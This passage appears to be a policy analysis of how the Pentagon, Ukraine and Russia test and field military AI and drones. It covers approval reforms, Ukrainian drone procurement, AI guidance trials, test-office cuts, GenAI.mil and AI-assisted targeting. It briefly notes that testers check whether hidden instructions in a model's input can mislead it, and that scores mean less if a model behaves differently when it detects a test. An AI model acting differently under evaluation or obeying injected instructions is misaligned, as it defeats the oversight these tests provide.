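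Have Remy's engineers prepared for such differences by randomly varying the simulated conditions, so that agents could not rely on one version of the physics. They moved the best agents through increasingly realistic simulators. After flights, they reproduced the agents' real behaviour in simulation and used the results to make corrections. Flight tests therefore improve the simulator as well as the agent, which makes the next version easier to check.

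Few large weapons programmes seem to plan their testing this way. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared Pentagon policy with the practices of leading companies, which design, test and revise products in short cycles and use digital twins, virtual copies that engineers can test alongside the real product. GAO found some of these practices in the rules for software and urgent purchases. They were largely missing from the rules for the two types of programme that account for most weapons spending, and from the main planning documents of the programmes it reviewed.

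GAO reviewed eight programmes and judged them by their documents, so it did not measure how many teams test iteratively in practice. It also did not assess Hegseth's November 2025 order to modernise test facilities and reduce test oversight, which came after GAO had finished its draft. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

Test facilities cost less per user when many programmes share them. The X-62A is one such shared facility, and in April 2026 it flew an AI agent from an outside supplier. Congress also told the Pentagon to set up a shared testing environment, or "sandbox", for AI. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon had not done so by August 2026, although the deadline had passed.

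Sharing a facility saves less time if its users don't accept each other's results. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, gives the example of an AI system that predicts when aircraft engines will need repair. If the Air Force had certified it and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers would start again and would not have to read the Air Force's evidence. The services set their own standards for how much evidence is enough, and they label their test data differently. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, thinks the most useful remedy is common formats for describing models and data, which the services would have to create only once.

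### Approving the process instead of each version

Continuous authorisation applies similar reasoning to network security. An official approves the way a team builds, tests and monitors its software, and the team can then release new versions without a full review of each one. The Pentagon's 2022 policy requires constant monitoring of security controls, active defence against attacks and a secure process for producing the software. If the monitoring reveals a serious problem, the official can withdraw the approval.

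The Pentagon launched the Software Fast Track initiative in 2025 to speed up the initial approval too. Suppliers provide a list of their software's components and an outside security assessment, and automated tools help officials review this evidence. Kane and Chaudhry report that the initiative is based on the view that continuous monitoring protects fast-changing software better than a single review.

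How much time these reforms could save depends on how long approval took before. Courtney puts the usual wait at three to six months or longer in all three services, while Kane and Chaudhry put it at 12 to 18 months. Cutting the wait to one month would save two to five months per approval on Courtney's three-to-six-month range, and 11 to 17 months on Kane and Chaudhry's. The one-day and 90-day approvals that some programmes advertise are not a fair estimate of a newcomer's wait after the reforms.

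Courtney also points out that the board Hegseth set up to remove barriers deals with obstacles one at a time, after they arise. A standing route to approval would help every later version of a system without requiring anyone to drop a check, while a waiver from the board helps one system only once.

The comparison with run-time assurance is imperfect because network monitoring may detect an intrusion only after data has leaked, while a flight monitor acts before the aircraft crosses a limit. Security monitoring also does not measure whether an AI model gives correct answers. Kane and Chaudhry want testers to compare each new version with human analysts on classified data, and to check how often it invents facts and whether hidden instructions in its input can mislead it.

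Much of that work is also reusable. Once analysts have labelled a large set of images, testers can run every new model on it and compare the scores. The set will need regular additions because enemies change their equipment and camouflage. Good scores also mean less if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

### When a reusable tool pays for itself

Suppose that a tool takes *F* months to build and saves *d* months on every release. It has paid for itself once

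*number of releases = F / d*

In an invented example, a team needs three months to produce and check each release. If it first spent 24 months (*F*) building a monitor and a simulator, each release would take one month, a saving of two months (*d*). The team would recover the 24 months after 12 releases.

| Release | Reaches users without the tools | Reaches users with the tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | month 3 | month 25 |
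| 6th | month 18 | month 30 |
| 12th | month 36 | month 36 |
| 24th | month 72 | month 48 |

Troops who need the first version urgently would be much worse off with the tools, because they would wait 22 months longer for it. By the 24th release, users with the tools are two years ahead of where they would be without them. The same investment can therefore slow fielding at first and speed it up later, and researchers who looked only at first deliveries would see only the delay.

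The tools also need upkeep. If keeping the simulator accurate takes a month of work per release, the net saving falls from two months to one, and the team needs 24 releases to break even. But a team may be able to build the tools while it sends out early releases under the old checks. The work then requires money and staff but causes little delay for users. A team that borrows an existing tool, as ACE did, can see a net saving almost immediately.

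The result depends most on how often a system changes. If a missile's software changes every two years, 12 releases take 24 years, and the missile may be out of service by then. Updates to the missile-warning system on Marine Corps helicopters took six to eight weeks each to code and clear, so 12 would take about a year and a half. Ukrainian drone makers, who revise their products in response to feedback from the front, could reach 12 sooner.

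Commercial language models also change often, every few months according to Kane and Chaudhry, so they would gain the most from reusable checks. But they are difficult to protect with run-time assurance. Engineers can write a simple limit for altitude, and they can block a model from sending data outside a network or running certain commands. They have no comparable rule for checking whether an intelligence summary is true, so testers have to measure accuracy again for each new model.

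## How Ukraine shortened drone approval, and what it gave up

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine has cut approval time for new drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. It did this partly by dropping trials and inspections that were once required before troops received a weapon. Ukraine is therefore the largest test so far of Hegseth's argument that early use can replace much prior testing.

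Most of the weapons involved are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot usually steers into a target using video from an onboard camera. They are expendable, meaning cheap enough that armed forces accept their loss or failure. By January 2026 Ukrainian industry could make more than eight million of them a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). Much of the Ukrainian evidence concerns drones without AI, so it applies only partly to AI weapons.

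### From application to redesign

The best account of the change is *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Its author, Kateryna Bondar, is a former adviser to the Ukrainian government and based the figures partly on interviews with officials and companies.

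| Stage | Before 2022 | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what is needed | 3–6 months | weeks to a few months |
| Design and prototype | 3–20 years | a few weeks to 6 months |
| Trials and approval | 1–2 years | often 2 weeks for drones, up to 3 months for other weapons |
| Contract | 6–12 months | 1–6 months |
| Production and delivery | 2–5 years | 3–12 months |

Under the old system, the General Staff decided what the armed forces needed, and a state design bureau usually built the prototype. The factory tested it, and a military commission then put it through state trials. After the trials, officials gave the weapon a stock number in NATO's supply catalogue, a step called codification, and approved it for use. The defence ministry asked for money to buy it only after this approval. About 95 percent of purchases were secret, and companies without personal connections often heard of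 them only afterwards.

This system produced few new weapons. In 2021 the defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, said it had met only 13 percent of the General Staff's requests for new or upgraded equipment since 2014. About a fifth of development projects had been running for 20 years or more.

A new drone now goes through roughly these steps:

1. A company designs the drone, often after talking directly to soldiers, and writes its own technical specification.
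2. The company applies through the defence ministry to the General Staff's directorate for unmanned systems, which runs the necessary tests. Companies that need a test range can book a state one online.
3. The company submits five documents covering the drone's purpose, design, specifications and test results. If they are in order, officials codify the drone and approve it for use.
4. The state's Defence Procurement Agency buys the drone, or military units order it themselves.
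5. Units fly it and record the results in the military's digital systems.
6. The company changes the design in response, sometimes with engineers working close to the front.

Ukraine saved the most approval time through a wartime rule that lets new weapons skip every step of the full procedure except the last, permission for use in operations. That permission is valid only while the war lasts, and officials expect every system to go through full adoption afterwards. In 2024 the government also cut the official time limit for this step from 20 days to 10. That December it approved a permanent simplified procedure for buying Ukrainian drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Kyiv to simplify procurement of drones, electronic warfare equipment*.

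A second round of changes followed in March 2026. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification* that a company can now get a product codified before the state confirms a need for it. Companies also approve their own technical specifications. For drones and short-range jamming equipment, the maker's quality certificate replaces state quality inspection. Ammunition makers can skip demonstration trials if state representatives approved the plan for earlier trials and took part in them, according to the law firm Sayenko Kharenko in *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products* (2026).

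These changes carry different risks. Codifying a product before the state confirms a need avoids a wait without changing the product's tests. Ending state quality inspection means troops must rely on the maker's honesty and competence.

Trials and approval also took only one or two years of the old process, whose stages before 2022 add up to between 6.75 and 28.5 years. Ukraine saved much more time by turning to private companies that built drones from commercial parts than by shortening approval. Comparing the old and new timelines exaggerates the gain, because the old averages cover missiles and other heavy weapons as well as drones.

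Today a drone waits longer for a contract and for production than for approval. In 2024 the ministry signed contracts for 41 percent of drone types within three months of codifying them, according to Ukrinform's *MoD allocates over UAH 87B for drones this year*. The other 59 percent waited longer or got no ministry contract.

### Brave1 and the 80/20 rule

Brave1, the state's defence technology cluster, connects military units, private companies and government buyers. It tells companies what units need, holds competitions, gives grants, organises trials and runs an online market for weapons. Phachulia (2026), in *Innovation Under Fire*, credits Brave1 with reducing bureaucratic delay between prototype and use, but also finds that decentralised development makes coordination and accountability harder.

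State auditors examined Brave1's grants for 2024 and the first half of 2025. They counted 437 contracts worth UAH 745 million, averaging about UAH 1.7 million ($41,000), according to dev.ua's *Does the Accounting Chamber have any complaints*. Some of the state-funded products reached combat. But the fund that pays the grants had not defined its performance targets well, so the auditors found it hard to judge how effective the spending was.

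Units have gained more say over what they receive. In December 2024 the government began sending drone money directly to them and set aside $650 million for the next 11 months. Under a separate scheme, yeBaly, units earn points for hits confirmed on video and spend them on Brave1's market. Units had already ordered equipment worth UAH 14 billion this way in 2026 and received more than 181,000 items, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Over 181,000 drones, EW systems and other equipment delivered to front* (2026). About 95 percent of drone units had joined the scheme.

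In March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, extended the use of combat results to central drone purchases. The General Staff now describes the features it needs without naming a model. The state then buys drones according to a ranking based on data from five military systems that record flights, hits, purchases and equipment use. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Moves to Data-Driven Drone Purchases Using Battlefield Analytics* reports that under Fedorov's order, 80 percent of the money for drones goes to models that have proved effective in combat and 20 percent to new ones. Fedorov wanted to end what he called a "zoo" of ineffective drones that soldiers had to modify in the trenches.

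Corruption was another reason for the change. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, the NACP (2026), had warned that ordering drones by product name gave officials too much discretion and encouraged lobbying. StateWatch's *DOT's March Procurements* (2026), an independent review of purchases, confirms that the General Staff had switched to technical requirements by April. The government dismissed Fedorov in July, before he could see the results (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine dismissed its defense minister in July*).

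Combat results are more realistic than factory tests, but they can mislead. A drone flown by the best pilots will look better than the same drone flown by beginners. Units that earn points for hits have less reason to record a drone that never took off. The 80 percent rule may also concentrate purchases on a few successful models, and a new Russian jamming method could then disable much of the supply at once.

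Newcomers can't show combat results before anyone has used their products in combat. In April 2026 the government set up an experimental route for them. The ministry can buy a new product quickly, units try it in combat, and the ministry adds it to its supply plans only if it works. The stated aim was to stop new products from reaching units in an "unsystematic and uncontrolled" way, according to the NACP's *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism for the procurement* (2026).

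Ukraine has moved much of its checking from before fielding to after it. Confirming hits on video, comparing models and removing bad ones take money and staff. This work counts as safety investment even though troops already have the drones.

### The tests that remain

Brave1 and the ministry still develop a test method for each class of drone. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials* describes one trial in which eight companies flew a new type of FPV drone up to 25 kilometres and attacked targets under several kinds of jamming. Only some of the drones completed all the tests. Companies without government contracts can take part in such trials, and a good result starts the contracting process.

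In September 2026 the ministry reported its first large trial of AI guidance under a single scenario. Seven companies entered modules that steer a drone into a moving vehicle. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, then find and lock onto a lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away. Once it had locked on, the pilot let go of the controls and the drone had to hit the vehicle.

Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven teams passed, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence recommended their modules for purchase, according to its *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*.

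Three attempts give only a rough idea of how reliable a module is. If a module hits with probability *p* each time, and attempts are independent, its chance of passing is

*3p² − 2p³*

| True hit rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 90% | 97% |

A module that misses half the time would therefore have a 50 percent chance of passing. Requiring 14 hits in 20 attempts would lower that chance to 6 percent, while a module with an 80 percent hit rate would still pass 91 percent of the time. The longer test would use up to 17 more drones per team, or about 120 in all, which is few for a country that makes millions. In this case, a little more testing could save money without adding much delay.

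The published pass mark also covers only hits on a military vehicle that the drone was supposed to attack. It does not measure how often a module would lock onto a civilian car or an already destroyed vehicle. To measure that, the ministry would need to run a trial with several kinds of vehicle and count the wrong choices.

### What AI guidance changed

Jamming often cuts the radio link between pilot and drone in the last part of a flight, when the drone is low and close to the enemy. A guidance module lets the drone continue towards a target the pilot has already selected. It may also help an unskilled or exhausted pilot who would otherwise miss.

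The most cited results come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which Bondar published in March 2025. It reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, and that troops often needed only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two sets of figures are consistent, since a success rate of 10–20 percent implies an average of five to ten drones per success, and a rate of 70–80 percent implies fewer than 1.5.

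Precision remained low. Units expected a drone to arrive within a "reasonable radius" of the target but did not count on it hitting a particular point, such as a tank's engine. The rates therefore mainly measure whether drones arrived near the target and are of little use for judging how often they destroyed the right one.

The figures are also estimates from interviews with officers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology. The study describes a three- to fourfold improvement, which matches a starting rate of about 20 percent. From 10 percent, the improvement would be at least sevenfold. Bondar's later study of purchasing gives a rise from about 20 percent to as much as 70 percent, but it is not an independent check.

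Even so, an improvement of this size would easily pay for itself. Steckler reports that one Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300 per drone. Suppose a basic drone costs $400 and arrives 15 percent of the time. Each arrival then costs about $2,700. With the module, the drone costs $700 and arrives 75 percent of the time, so each arrival costs about $930.

AI guidance also makes drones easier to use. Soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, while flying by hand used to require many hours of practice. Making the drones more reliable probably also sped up their routine use, because units no longer needed a highly skilled pilot for every drone.

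The technology spread slowly at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about one for every 200 drones it built that year. By September 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, units were using more than 70 AI and computer vision systems to strike targets, and successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since January. The ministry gave no starting number and no count of misses, so the increase shows wider use but not whether the modules have become more accurate.

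### Why people still fly the drones

Ukraine has strong reasons to replace its drone pilots with AI. It has fewer soldiers than Russia, pilots get tired, and a drone that doesn't need a radio link is harder to jam. Ukraine also has no special restrictions on developing or using military AI, and it had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon when CSIS studied the matter. Yet Steckler found in August 2026 that all of Ukraine's unmanned systems still needed at least one human pilot, and often a crew.

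The main obstacle is that the technology does not work well enough. Bad weather can disable sensors, and camouflaged or fast-moving vehicles are hard to track. A drone must also tell a working vehicle from a wreck and a soldier from a civilian. According to Steckler, the best object-detection models perform roughly 30 percent worse on the small computers that drones carry than in the laboratory. Better sensors and computers would add weight, drain the battery, and make the drone too expensive to throw away.

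Navigation is difficult too. A drone flying high can navigate by comparing the ground below with satellite pictures, but an FPV drone flies too low to have a similar reference. Many units now avoid jamming much more simply by connecting the drone to its pilot with a long fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control and reduces the need for autonomy.

In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry. People controlled the machines remotely, so reports of robot-only battles can give the wrong impression. In January 2026, the head of one drone company described progress on swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with each other, as "overstated".

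Policy also limits autonomy. The defence ministry says that a person still makes the decision to strike, and its September trial fits that rule as long as a pilot has approved the target before letting go of the controls. Bondar told Nover, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield. Ukraine removed most of its approval barriers and still did not get fully autonomous weapons quickly, which suggests that shorter approvals would not deliver them quickly elsewhere either.

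### Defective drones and wasted money

Soldiers say supply has improved greatly since 2022 but quality varies (LB.ua, 2025). In September 2025 Serhii Sternenko, who runs a charity that supplies drones, said that up to 60 percent of the FPV drones bought by the state were unusable or needed major changes. If that share applied to the two million drones he mentioned, as many as 1.2 million were affected (Haladei, 2025, *Up to 60% of state-ordered FPV drones unusable or require reworking*).

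The Defence Procurement Agency gave a very different account the same day, saying that a new buying procedure had saved almost UAH 511 million while keeping quality high, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Scandal with state procurement of FPV*. Sternenko made his claim on social media and had an interest in showing that charities supply better drones than the state does. But the government evidently took the criticism seriously, since he later became an adviser to the defence minister. A deputy minister, Ivan Havryliuk, also acknowledged that only some of the available models were effective enough, according to the Odessa Journal's *Ivan Havryliuk*.

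Lighter testing may not be the main cause of the problem. Sternenko blamed the General Staff for ordering the wrong models and said deliveries took one to six months. A drone that worked when officials approved it can be useless six months later if Russia has learned to jam its radio frequency. Longer trials would not prevent that and could make it more likely by adding to the delay.

Some failures point to weak quality control. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, complained that his troops needed six drones to destroy a Russian command post because the warheads were too weak. Two should have been enough, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine's top drone commander calls out warhead quality problems*. The drone's maker buys its warheads from other companies and says it cuts open every twentieth one to look for defects. That can reveal bad filling, but a test explosion would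 better show whether a warhead can bring down a building.

In another case, the security service (SSU) accused a businessman of fitting cheap cameras and video transmitters to drones after winning a town council's order for 1,000 of them. The SSU said nearly a third of the $395,000 contract was stolen. A proper inspection on delivery might have caught the bad parts. Since March 2026, however, the state can accept a maker's certificate instead, which gives little protection if the maker is dishonest.

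Some foreign drones have also performed poorly. Ukrainian servicemen told Defence Blog that Latvian AtlasPro reconnaissance drones, which arrived in 2022, failed operational testing and went into storage because of software errors and poor reliability (*Ukrainian troops halt use of AtlasPro recon drones*). A short trial before the purchase could have revealed these problems.

Ukrainian troops have also jammed their own drones. The country has more than 500 drone makers and about 200 makers of jammers and other electronic warfare equipment. Neighbouring units can buy from them without coordinating frequencies. Testing each drone alone would miss this problem, which appears only when many units switch on their equipment in the same area. Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of drones lost this way.

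The financial audits are alarming, but they mostly concern other matters. An audit of drone purchases for 2024 and early 2025 found that more than half the contracts for Ukrainian-made systems broke procurement law and that some deliveries were late. It valued the shortcomings at over UAH 77 billion, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Problems with drone procurement*. A broader audit put non-compliance across all weapons purchases at almost UAH 350 billion and found that buyers had spent UAH 580 billion of UAH 614 billion without competition, according to the Accounting Chamber of Ukraine's *Procurement and Development of Weapons and Military Equipment in 2024–2025* (2026).

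These sums measure broken rules and poor management, not money wasted on bad weapons. The government and parliament also amended the main procurement rules 95 times during the war. NABU's *Corruption in procurement of UAVs and electronic warfare systems* describes bribes of up to 30 percent of a contract's value, but corruption is a separate problem from weak testing, since a drone can pass every test and still be overpriced.

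Nobody has measured how much of Ukraine's waste comes from lighter approval. Before 2022, the country also wasted money, on projects that ran for decades and produced nothing. Even if half of all drones need rework, a force that receives a million usable drones this year is better off than one that waits two years for approval.

### American drones under Russian jamming

The United States takes longer to approve drones, but several of its drones did badly in Ukraine. The Switchblade munition was in American service before 2022, and US troops had used it in Afghanistan, where the enemy had little ability to jam it. Its early tests had not prepared it for heavy jamming.

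Autonomous drones from American start-ups had similar problems. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that they made errors, were hard to repair and failed under fairly basic jamming. It is unclear how much official testing these drones had gone through, so they are weaker evidence than Switchblade about the value of American approval. Switchblade shows that a weapon can pass a formal approval process and still be unready if the tests leave out what the enemy will do.

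Some American companies recovered by working in Ukraine. Steckler reports that firms backed by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, developed and tested their drones on the battlefield. Their interceptors and attack drones have since flown thousands of missions. These companies got better test conditions, so their success supports realistic testing as much as less testing. A U.S. test range with strong, regularly updated jamming could provide some of the same benefit before troops depend on the drones.

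### Russia's changes to the Geran

Russia has moved even faster than Ukraine in changing one of its main weapons, the Geran. This is Russia's version of the Shahed, an Iranian propeller-driven drone that flies hundreds of miles and explodes on its target. In CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, Bondar and Nicole Errera traced the Geran's changes through wreckage and other evidence. They found that Russia puts new parts into use without lengthy requalification, and that engineers keep what works and drop the rest.

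Navigation antennas are the clearest example. Jammers drown out satellite signals, and an antenna with more elements can block interference from more directions. An antenna with four elements can resist three sources of jamming, and one with eight can resist seven. The Geran's antenna had four elements in 2023, eight by January 2025 and sixteen by March 2025. Another sixteen-element layout appeared three months later. One drone that Ukraine shot down on 15 October 2025 contained a receiver installed only a week earlier.

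Big improvements still took much longer than a few weeks. In November 2023 Ukrainians found a Geran with a mobile phone modem taped to its tail, apparently to report where air defences had shot it down. A standard version of the modem appeared in early 2025, and almost all Gerans carried it by June, 19 months after the first was found. Other experiments never became standard equipment, including a Starlink satellite terminal found on a Geran in September 2024.

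Rapid change also produced bad designs. Ukraine's interception rate rose from 77 percent in February 2024 to 97 percent in May. The cause, according to what appears to be a Russian technical report, was a new eight-element antenna, which seems to have been two older units placed side by side. It is uncertain whether the Geran itself carried that version. If it did, Russia lost many drones to the flaw, and a better, circular antenna was in use only by January 2025.

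A jet engine later doubled the drone's top speed to about 300 miles per hour, but the old airframe was too weak for the forces at that speed. Russia had to design new airframes, and by August 2026 it had stopped making the first domestic jet version. Engineers could probably have found the airframe's weakness in ground tests. Learning by use is better suited to questions that depend on the enemy's response, such as how Ukraine will react to a new antenna.

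The American military would struggle to match this pace. It treats a fielded weapon as a finished product, and changing one requires a formal engineering proposal. CSIS notes that most such rules have defensible reasons. Russia also bears little of the harm when a Geran drone fails. If jamming pushes one off course, its warhead of 110 pounds or more may still land on a Ukrainian home.

### When use can replace prior testing

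The Ukrainian and Russian cases suggest that fielding a weapon first and learning from its failures makes sense under five conditions: failures do little harm, users can see them, users report them quickly, one fault does not affect many systems at once, and waiting would lead to more deaths than the faults would.

The last condition involves a comparison that can be written as a rough sum. If testing would find and remove a serious fault, fielding first saves more lives when

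*lives saved per month of use × months of testing > chance of the fault × lives lost to it per month × months until someone stops it*

Suppose a hypothetical weapon would save ten lives a month but needs three months of testing, so waiting would lose 30 lives. It also has a 50 percent chance of a fault that kills 20 people a month. Fielding it first is better if users notice and stop the fault in less than three months. If the fault stays hidden for a year, the expected loss from it is 120 lives, and testing first is much better. This calculation gives equal weight to civilian and military deaths, which commanders may not do.

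Users notice common failures sooner than rare ones. Ten flights are usually enough to tell a drone that arrives 75 percent of the time from one that arrives 15 percent of the time. A unit that keeps any model arriving on at least five of ten flights will wrongly reject the better drone about 2 percent of the time and wrongly keep the worse one about 1 percent of the time. Rare faults, such as the one-in-50 targeting error discussed earlier, are much harder to find.

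| Condition | Expendable drone | Autonomous fighter | Language model that proposes targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure is cheap | Usually, a few hundred dollars and a missed target | No, tens of millions of dollars and possibly lives | No, possibly a strike on civilians |
| Users can see it | Mostly, on video | A crash, yes; poor judgement, less so | Often not |
| They report it quickly | Yes, if units also log failed flights | Yes, but from few flights | Only if someone checks each strike afterwards |
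| It does not spread | Partly, because there are many makers | No, aircraft share software | No, many users share one model |
| Waiting is deadlier | Yes, in Ukraine | Not in peacetime | Depends on how well analysts do without it |

An expendable drone comes closest to meeting all five conditions. It still needs some checks before soldiers use it, because its warhead could explode in their hands. It would need more testing if its software chose targets itself. A miss does little harm, but an attack on an ambulance or a friendly vehicle can't be undone, and it destroys the drone that could have recorded the error.

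An autonomous fighter meets few of these conditions. A software fault could ground the whole fleet or cause a collision with a crewed aircraft, and in peacetime the military loses little by waiting. Engineers can still learn a great deal from using the aircraft once run-time assurance limits the harm a failure can do, as it did on the X-62A.

A language model that proposes targets is the weakest candidate for shortened approval, because operators may defer to its errors and investigators may never trace a bad strike to those errors. Maven's accuracy in the Iran campaign was not measured, which suggests that even a widely used system can teach people little.

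The military could first run such a model alongside human analysts without acting on its proposals. Analysts would record each proposal and later compare it with what they learned about the target. This would test the model on real data from a real enemy without its mistakes harming anyone. It would also delay the model's use in strikes by weeks or months, depending on how many targets analysts could verify. If they verified 1,000 proposals in a month, that would be enough to detect a common error, but they could still miss one that occurs once in several thousand proposals.

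## What followed when the Pentagon cut its own checks

Since May 2025 the Pentagon has cut the staff of its test office, set up a board to waive its own rules and ordered faster adoption of new AI models. If checks had been a main cause of delay, useful AI should have reached troops sooner after these changes, and some of it did. But in the same period there was a war with Iran, Congress provided extra money and commercial models became much better, so the timing alone isn't enough to tell what the cuts achieved. A better test is whether any of the removed checks had been delaying the systems that arrived quickly.

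### The cuts to the test office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), gave officials seven days to send dismissal notices and end all contractor support. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

Reports of the size of the cut vary because they count different things.

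| Measure | Before | Under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Civilian posts actually filled, according to GAO | 106 | up to 30 |
| Civilian and military staff, according to a defence official | 94 (82 + 12) | 45 (30 + 15) |

The first two rows come from Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, and the third from Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The cut was therefore 76 percent of authorised civilian posts but 52 percent of the people on staff. The two articles give different figures for how many civilians worked there, and neither explains the difference.

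The office regained some civilian posts and had 45 by September 2025, according to Scanlon. That figure excludes military staff, while the 45 in Hegseth's order includes them.

The contractors included the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that managed the office's test data. GAO found in its June 2026 review of the cuts that stopping the institute's work disrupted access to those data for about two months.

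Hegseth could not abolish the most important check, because Congress had written it into law. A major weapons programme still can't move to full-rate production until the test office has reported on its operational testing. The order removed many of the people who do this work, so it could slow programmes down if reports have to wait for someone to write them. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, but it did not measure any resulting delay.

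### The waiver board and the 30-day target

In August 2025 the Pentagon also placed its AI office under the research and engineering chief, so the office no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The stated aim was to drive AI adoption.

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly. The board can waive "non-statutory" requirements, which are those the Pentagon set for itself, and send other obstacles to senior officials for a quick decision. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying in a speech that barriers such as testing and security approval "are now treated as operational risks". There appears to be no public list of the board's waivers, so it is hard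 to link any of them to a system that arrived sooner.

The Department of War also made the ability to meet the strategy's 30-day target for new models a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. A company that wants several months to test a model for military use could therefore lose business to one that doesn't.

Hegseth named seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil, the Swarm Forge project and a network of AI agents for planning and managing battles. Each had six months, until 9 July 2026, to give a first demonstration with the people who would use it.

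### What Trump's June order kept and dropped

Trump's order of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, still requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing and evaluation, for AI across the national security agencies. It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money, and for more research on reliability and control. The standard test methods were due in early October, but the White House requires their publication only "where appropriate".

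The order revoked Biden's memorandum and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had banned some uses of AI and required agencies to assess and test high-impact systems before using them, although officials could grant waivers. The Biden administration had also relied on a civilian standards body to test frontier models, with the companies' consent. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, the new approach brings testing into the national security agencies and makes assurance a contract term.

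How much the order weakened these duties depends on a replacement policy that was due in September. Under NSPM-11, this policy should resemble the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, and those rules also require testing before high-impact AI is used. Much of Biden's testing requirement could therefore return in another form. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), however, the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

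Kane and Chaudhry object that the order does not assign assurance to a particular office or fund it. This is mostly right, though the order names officials to write the test methods. It does not specify who must apply them to each new model. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute the 30-day deadline for new models to NSPM-11, but that deadline comes from Hegseth's strategy. NSPM-11 calls only for access "without delay."

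### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the clearest example of successful fast fielding. It had about 1.3 million users within five months of its launch and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September an official reported more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is about two-thirds of the three million people the platform is meant to serve.

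The removed checks don't explain this growth. The platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, a month before Hegseth announced the waiver board. The test office oversees weapons programmes, so it would not normally have reviewed a general office assistant. A simpler explanation is that the Pentagon bought a finished commercial product and gave nearly everyone access at once.

Much of the work is also routine, so early faults do little harm. One use is drafting the reports that Congress requires, which rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026).

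Security approval did slow the expansion of GenAI.mil. In January Hegseth promised that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, would join the platform "later this month". It arrived on 31 August, together with ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to be available in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*).

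Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT joined only after months of security testing. This supports Hegseth's complaint that approvals hold AI back, since the testing evidently took much longer than 30 days. The testers' findings are not public, so it is unclear whether the delay was justified. Staff probably lost little by waiting, since they already had Gemini. Grok's seven-month delay may have had other causes. The 30-day target may be more realistic for updating an approved supplier's model than for bringing in a new supplier, which takes more work.

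### The LUCAS drone

LUCAS, an attack drone that costs about $35,000, went from contract to combat in less than a year. The US military sent it to the Middle East in December 2025 and first used it in combat at the start of the Iran war. By comparison, the Fire Scout helicopter took more than seven years to get from contract to clearance.

The design accounts for much of the difference. LUCAS closely resembles Iran's Shahed, and its maker, the Arizona company SpektreWorks, had already built a similar drone as a practice target. LUCAS doesn't have to land on a ship or fly for years, and a failure costs far less than losing a helicopter. The military also urgently wanted a cheap weapon of this kind.

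The cuts to the test office probably had little to do with how quickly LUCAS was fielded, because the office concentrates on much larger programmes. In July 2025 Hegseth loosened the rules for buying small drones, but LUCAS is larger than the types that order mainly covered. Lighter paperwork may still have helped. The case mainly shows that the Pentagon can field an expendable weapon quickly when the design is simple and senior officials want it. It is weak evidence about AI, because a drone can strike a fixed target without being able to recognise it.

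### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The war began at the end of February 2026, seven weeks after Hegseth issued his strategy. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They say the pace of operations was more than twice that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven's managers say the system has since reached 5,000 targets in one day.

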